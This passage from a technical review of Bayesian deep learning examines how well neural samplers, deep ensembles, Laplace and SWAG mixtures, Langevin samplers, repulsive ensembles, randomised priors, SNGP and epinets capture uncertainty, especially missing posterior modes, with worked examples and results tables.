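Xu proposes a check for *neural samplers*, networks trained to draw samples from a distribution whose density $\tilde p$ one can calculate only up to a constant. The check has four steps:

1. Start an optimiser from many random points over a wide region, and use the curvature to finish each run precisely at a peak $\theta_j$.
2. Estimate each peak's mass with a Laplace approximation, $m_j=\tilde p(\theta_j)\,(2\pi)^{d/2}/\sqrt{\det A_j}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $A_j$ is the curvature of $-\log\tilde p$ at the peak. Dividing by the total gives the peak's share $p_j$.
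3. Draw samples from the neural sampler and assign each one to the nearest peak, measuring distance relative to the peak's width. This gives the shares $q_j$.
4. Add up the shortfalls, $M=\sum_j\max(0,\,p_j-q_j)$.

If three modes hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the mass and the sampler visits them 90%, 10% and 0% of the time, the missing mass is 0% + 20% + 20% = 40%. Even a large error in the Laplace approximation doesn't affect this result if the approximation is off by the same factor for every mode.

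The table compares the check with sequential Monte Carlo, which gradually moves a population of points from a simple distribution to the target to estimate the normalising constant. All three targets have 16 dimensions and a known answer. Compute is given relative to the amount used to train the sampler, and errors are in the estimated share of missing mass.

| Target | Cost of check | Error of check | Cost of sequential Monte Carlo | Error of sequential Monte Carlo |
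|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Gaussians | 2.7% | 0.018 | 70.5% | 0.015 |
| 32 non-Gaussian modes | 2.7% | 0.001 | 281.7% | 0.008 |
| The same 32 modes, rotated and stretched | 2.7% | 0.001 | 281.7% | 0.111 |

The check also has a self-test that compares the peaks from all its restarts with those from a quarter of them. It gives a warning if using all the restarts increases the number of peaks or their total mass by at least 10%, or if peaks that only one restart reached hold at least 5% of the mass. Sixteen of 60 runs passed, and 15 of those had an error below 0.01.

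A search can pass the self-test and still miss a mode. If each restart has a 1% chance of reaching a certain mode, 32 restarts have a 72% chance of missing it, and the self-test can't detect that. Xu proves that no finite number of evaluations can rule out a missing mode.

The search also missed most of the roughly 1,500 energy minima of a 13-atom cluster. Runs of 6,000 restarts found between 413 and 446 of them. At high temperatures, where many minima matter, the first 500 restarts captured only 3% to 4% of the probability mass that the full search found. Much of the mass at these temperatures lies in wide, flat minima, which an optimiser doesn't necessarily reach most often.

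Xu did not test the check on network weights, and it would probably not work on them without major changes. Its computing time grows with the number of dimensions and would match the sampler's training time at about 700 dimensions. Even a small network can have thousands of weights. The check would also count duplicate modes as missing. If the search found 1,000 reordered copies of one solution and $q$ covered only one, the check would report 99.9% of the mass missing, even though $q$ would make the right predictions.

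Searching for missing modes is attractive for neural samplers because finding one takes much less computation than retraining the sampler. For a neural network's posterior, however, each restart of the search amounts to training another network, so one might as well add any new solution to an ensemble.

### Checks for a trained network

The most direct check on a real network is to fit the same approximation from several random starts and compare the predictions. As with the ensemble of dropout networks, the BALD score of the pooled samples is the sum of disagreement between runs and disagreement within them. If each run has a BALD score of 0.05 bits at some input and the pooled samples have 0.60, the other 0.55 bits come from differences between runs, which no single run represents. The comparison should use inputs that the program might select, since runs can agree on ordinary test data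 and differ elsewhere. For a fine-tuned model, the comparison should also include separately pretrained copies if possible.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. If 5% of training runs lead to a certain kind of solution, there is a 77% chance that five runs all miss it, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it. All the runs can also share an error caused by the training method.

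Another check is to hold out a whole cluster of inputs, as in the gap splits by Foong and colleagues, and compare the errors there with the predicted standard deviations $s(x)$:

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(y_i-\mu(x_i))^2}{s(x_i)^2}}$$

On clusters held out of training, the ratio of typical error to predicted standard deviation should be about 1. If errors are around 0.5 and the predicted standard deviations are 0.1, the ratio is 5. A ratio well above 1 indicates overconfidence but can't establish whether a missing mode is the cause. For active learning, the ranking of inputs by uncertainty matters more than this ratio, so one should also check whether inputs from the held-out clusters get higher uncertainty than test inputs from familiar clusters.

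One can test whether the approximation is at fault by shrinking the problem until Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or a Gaussian process gives a trustworthy reference, then comparing predictions in gaps between data points and far from the data. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) report in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that deep ensembles can come closer to the exact predictive distribution than standard Bayesian approximations do. They also argue that accurate predictions don't require faithful posterior samples, which is a reason to compare predictions rather than weights. Failure on a small network is a clear warning, though passing there doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a large one.

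### Mixtures around several solutions

The simplest repair for missing modes is to train several networks and put a Gaussian around each. *MultiSWAG*, which Wilson and Izmailov proposed, does this with SWAG, which collects the weights for its Gaussian by continuing training with a high constant or cyclical learning rate. Repeating this from $K$ random starts gives

$$q(w)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal N(w;\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

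*Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a last-layer Laplace approximation around each network. It compares this method, MoLA, with MultiSWAG on networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the table, "ranking" is the probability that a CIFAR-10 image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one.

| Method | Average confidence on house numbers | Ranking against house numbers | Ranking against CIFAR-100 |
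|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.5% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| SWAG | 69.3% | 91.6% | 88.2% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 60.5% | 93.6% | 90.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 62.8% | 95.4% | 91.3% |
| MultiSWAG | 57.0% | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| MoLA | 52.3% | 96.2% | 92.0% |

MultiSWAG's ranking against house numbers was four percentage points better than SWAG's but only 0.2 points better than a deep ensemble's. Most of MultiSWAG's gain in ranking therefore came from using several networks, while the Gaussians mainly lowered confidence. MoLA's Gaussians helped somewhat more. Unlike a plain ensemble, they also limit confidence far from the data when all the networks agree.

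Training either mixture with five networks takes about five times the computation of training a single network, plus a small amount for the Gaussians. At prediction time, MoLA needs one pass per network because it has an approximate formula for the average over the last layer, while MultiSWAG needs one pass per sampled set of weights. Eschenhagen and colleagues also applied MoLA to a single network containing several subnetworks, which saved computation with little loss of performance.

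Each mixture misses any mode that none of its networks found. Separate fine-tuning runs can all end in one mode, as Seligmann and colleagues suspect happened in their text tasks. Weighting the networks equally can also give a mode the wrong share of the probability mass. The comparison above doesn't show whether the mixtures choose better data, although their rankings suggest that a plain ensemble would do nearly as well.

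### Sampling from several starts

A sampler can describe the region around each solution without assuming that it is Gaussian. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) train a deep ensemble, then start one sampling chain from each network. Each chain simulates a particle that, unlike in HMC, moves at constant speed, while the gradient of the log posterior and small random kicks change only its direction. The sampler also has no accept-or-reject step and instead keeps its steps short enough to limit numerical errors in the particle's energy.

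Each chain takes 60,000 steps, of which the last 10,000 provide samples. On a bicycle-rental dataset, training the ensemble took 5.7 minutes and sampling took another 5.4. Sampling with NUTS, a self-tuning version of HMC, took 48.3 minutes. The new method's average test error was 0.236, compared with 0.242 for NUTS and 0.251 for the plain ensemble. Across six small regression datasets, training and sampling together took two to five times as long as training the ensemble alone. The multiple relative to training one network is two to five times the number of networks in the ensemble.

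Sommer and colleagues also compared single chains with ensembles on pictures of clothing. The number of weights made a striking difference:

| Method | Accuracy with 7,452 weights | Accuracy with 61,706 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Single network (average) | 74.2% | 89.0% |
| Single chain (average) | 76.7% | 91.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| Ensemble of chains | 88.5% | 92.5% |

In the smaller network, using several starting points mattered much more than sampling around one solution. In the larger network, a single chain was as accurate as the deep ensemble. This fits the evidence that modes are better connected in larger networks, but two networks are too few to establish a trend.

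Each step of this method uses the whole training set, which is impractical for large datasets. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the gradient from a small batch, and the noise in that estimate replaces the random kicks. The simplest version failed on a network with 428,000 weights. They prove that noise that is stronger in some directions than in others biases the samples, so they rescale the gradients to even out the noise. They also reject steps with unusually large energy errors.

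With these changes, the sampler reached 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a network of 11.2 million weights, compared with 90.0% for the deep ensemble. An older stochastic-gradient sampler, cSGLD, did equally well. On a vision transformer with 22 million weights, the sampler's average log-likelihood per test image was −0.77, compared with −0.99 for the ensemble, but its accuracy was less than half a percentage point higher.

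Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains, because the rescaling treats each weight separately and ignores correlations in the noise. Both methods also rely on the initial training runs to find the modes, and they average the chains equally. Their published comparisons cover predictions but not decisions about what to label or try next.

### Pushing the networks apart

*Repulsive ensembles* are interacting-particle methods, which train networks together and push them apart. One common update for network $i$ follows the direction

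$$\nabla_{w_i}\log p(w_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}$$

where $k$ measures how similar two networks are. The first term improves the fit and the second pushes the networks apart. The repulsion is meant to bring the group closer to a sample from the posterior, which independent training doesn't guarantee, as *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) points out.

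The repulsive force can act on the networks' weights, internal features, gradients with respect to the input, or outputs (*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, 2024). Applying it to the outputs avoids the problem of reordered copies, which have different weights but compute the same function, but it requires choosing the inputs at which to compare the networks. A force applied only at training inputs competes with fitting the data and doesn't directly make the networks disagree elsewhere.

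The force also depends on how far apart the networks' outputs are. If two outputs differ by $\delta$ and their similarity is $k=e^{-\delta^2/2h^2}$, the force on each has size $\delta k/\big(h^2(1+k)\big)$. This is zero if the outputs are identical, $0.38/h$ if they differ by $h$, and only $0.001/h$ if they differ by $4h$. The force therefore can't separate networks with identical outputs, and it has little effect on networks whose outputs are several times $h$ apart.

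Training an ensemble of five networks takes at least five times the computation of training one, and the networks can't train independently because each update depends on all the others.

Training high-capacity networks to disagree can also make an ensemble's predictions worse. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles of image and other classifiers, using methods that trade the performance of individual networks for diversity. Encouraging diversity often hurt ensembles of high-capacity networks, and discouraging it was often harmless. In a comparison of more than 1,000 ensembles, using larger networks helped much more than mixing architectures or training methods, even though the larger networks disagreed less.

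For example, if five networks all give the correct label a probability of 98%, the ensemble's loss is 0.02 nats. Pushing one network down to 50% lowers the average to 88.4% and raises the loss to 0.12 nats. It also raises BALD, so a program might request a label the ensemble already predicted correctly. Abe's results concern predictive performance, so they leave open whether repulsion at well-chosen unfamiliar inputs would improve data selection.

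### What the spread of an ensemble measures

The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, so it is not obvious why their disagreement should measure uncertainty from limited data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) examines this with the *bootstrap*, a frequentist method. Jain and Bates repeatedly reweight the training examples at random and retrain the network to see how much its predictions would change with different data.

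They prove that BALD computed from the bootstrap approaches the exact Bayesian value as the dataset grows. In a yes-or-no problem, both are approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2p(1-p)}$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability and $p$ is the true one. If $\hat p$ has a standard deviation of 0.05, this gives 0.005 nats at $p=0.5$ and 0.026 nats at $p=0.95$. The same amount of disagreement therefore counts for more when the label is nearly certain.

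Jain and Bates then trained several networks on each reweighted dataset, which let them separate the effect of changing the data from the effect of randomness in training. Both columns below use slopes of fitted lines, with the effect of randomness in training set to 1.

| Dataset | Effect of changing the data | Disagreement in an ordinary deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.92 |
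| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| News articles | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Randomness in training accounted for most of the bootstrap's total uncertainty estimate, and an ordinary ensemble measured nearly all of that part. The bootstrap and the ensemble ranked inputs similarly, with correlations of at least 0.94. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of the bootstrap estimate, which is correct in theory.

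The proof doesn't fully support that conclusion. The theorem assumes that the model is correct, that the data determine a single best parameter setting, and that training finds it. Under those assumptions, the random seed would make no difference, so the theorem doesn't cover disagreement caused by the seed, which dominates in the experiments. The results show what ensemble disagreement consists of, but not that its size is correct.

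Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more examples does. If so, high disagreement at an input may mean that the prediction should be averaged over more networks, not that a label there would be especially useful. Conversely, if training leads every network to the same answer away from the data, even a large ensemble will give a low uncertainty estimate there.

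### Adding randomness that training can't remove

*Randomised prior functions* address the second problem. Each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network $f$ and a fixed network $p$ with its own random weights:

$$f(x)+\beta\,p(x)$$

Training changes only $f$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the random part, $p$. Near the data, $f$ learns to cancel $p$ because the sum has to fit the labels. Elsewhere, the labels don't constrain $f$, so the members keep different predictions.

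For example, in the earlier problem, the second input $x_2$ is 0 throughout the training data, so every member of an ordinary ensemble learns to ignore it. Suppose each member also has a random function $p(x)=ax_1+bx_2$, scaled by $\beta$ and added to its output, with its own $a$ and $b$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. Training makes $f$ cancel the $x_1$ term but not the $x_2$ term, which is always 0 in the data. At $x_2=5$, the remaining term therefore adds a standard deviation of $5\beta$ to the members' predictions.

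*Anchored ensembles* work in a similar way. An ordinary penalty on large weights pulls every member towards zero, whereas an anchored member is pulled towards its own random draw $w_0$ from the prior. For linear regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, one can minimise

$$\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_n\big(y_n+\varepsilon_n-w^\top x_n\big)^2+\frac1{\sigma_0^2}\|w-w_0\|^2$$

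where each $\varepsilon_n$ is fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $A=\sum_n x_nx_n^\top/\sigma^2+I/\sigma_0^2$. The solution is

$$w=A^{-1}\Big(\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_n x_n(y_n+\varepsilon_n)+\frac{w_0}{\sigma_0^2}\Big)$$

The random terms inside the brackets have covariance $A$, so $w$ has covariance $A^{-1}AA^{-1}=A^{-1}$, which is the posterior covariance. Its mean also matches the posterior mean, so each member is an exact posterior sample. In this linear model, a randomised prior function $p(x)=w_0^\top x$ with $\beta=1$ gives the same result. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, where training may stop at any of many solutions.

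Adding prior functions to an ensemble cut its joint loss by a quarter in the Neural Testbed. Training an ensemble of $M$ members with either prior functions or anchoring takes about $M$ times the computation of training one network. Prior functions also require an extra pass through each member's fixed network $p$, which doubles the time per prediction if $p$ is as large as the trained network $f$.

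The main difficulty is choosing $\beta$ or the prior variance. Doubling $\beta$ doubles the added spread away from the data but may hardly change the fit to the training set, so ordinary test data can't determine the right value. Held-out clusters are more informative. If $x_2$ turns out to be irrelevant, the added spread makes predictions worse, as happened to HMC on noisy images. Forced exploration, where practical, avoids this choice.

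The infinite-feature extension by Kristiadi and colleagues is a related method that needs no ensemble. The variance it adds is close to zero near the origin, where the method assumes the data lie, so its basic form adds little uncertainty in a gap between two clusters on either side of the origin.

### Keeping unfamiliar inputs apart

*SNGP*, short for spectral-normalised Gaussian process, tries to prevent feature collapse by controlling how much each layer can change distances. *Spectral normalisation* limits a weight matrix's largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector. In a residual layer, which computes $h(x)=x+g(x)$, suppose $g$ never stretches distances by more than a factor $L<1$. Then

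$$(1-L)\,\|x-x'\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le(1+L)\,\|x-x'\|$$

In the earlier example of feature collapse, a residual layer with $L=0.5$ would keep the inputs (2, 0) and (2, 100) at least 50 apart. A Gaussian process on top of the features can then give the unfamiliar input a high variance. If the kernel falls to zero with distance and the prior mean is zero, the predicted probability in a two-class problem returns to 50%.

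The guarantee weakens with depth. After ten layers with $L=0.5$, the guaranteed minimum distance is only 0.1% of the original. Layers that reduce the number of dimensions can't preserve every distance. Large distances between raw inputs may also be irrelevant to the task, as when only the background of a photograph changes.

Keller and colleagues report that single networks with distance-based uncertainty have matched or beaten deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. But good detection doesn't guarantee useful labels, as DDU's poor results in active learning showed.

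Their own robot experiment gave more encouraging results for decision-making, although it used a Gaussian process on an existing policy without spectral normalisation. The score worked about as well as an ensemble of two policies for choosing demonstrations, and as well or better for deciding when to hand a task to a stronger policy. It was also up to about 50 times faster to compute. Fitting it required one pass over the demonstrations and a matrix factorisation, with no further training. Keller and colleagues caution that the method fails if the policy's features don't separate familiar from unfamiliar situations. Spectral normalisation might help, but would require retraining the policy.

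### Reducing the cost with an epinet

An *epinet* is the small extra network that improved joint predictions in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. It receives the large network's features $\phi(x)$ and a random vector $z$, and adds its output to the original prediction:

$$f(x)+e(\phi(x),z)$$

Each value of $z$ defines a different function. Using the same $z$ for several inputs gives a joint prediction, and drawing one $z$ per decision gives a form of Thompson sampling. $e$ can include a random part that training doesn't change, as in a randomised prior function.

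The large network processes each input only once. If each run of the epinet takes 1% as much computation as the large network, 100 different predictions take about twice the computation of one ordinary prediction. An ensemble of 100 large networks takes 100 times the computation of one ordinary prediction.

An epinet saves computation by sharing features, so one that receives only $\phi(x)$ can't correct feature collapse. If the output of the epinet $e$ is $\sum_k z_k h_k(\phi(x))$, with ten independent standard Gaussian values $z_k$, the covariance between its outputs at two inputs is $\sum_k h_k(\phi(x))\,h_k(\phi(x'))$. The predictions can then vary in at most ten independent ways across any number of inputs.
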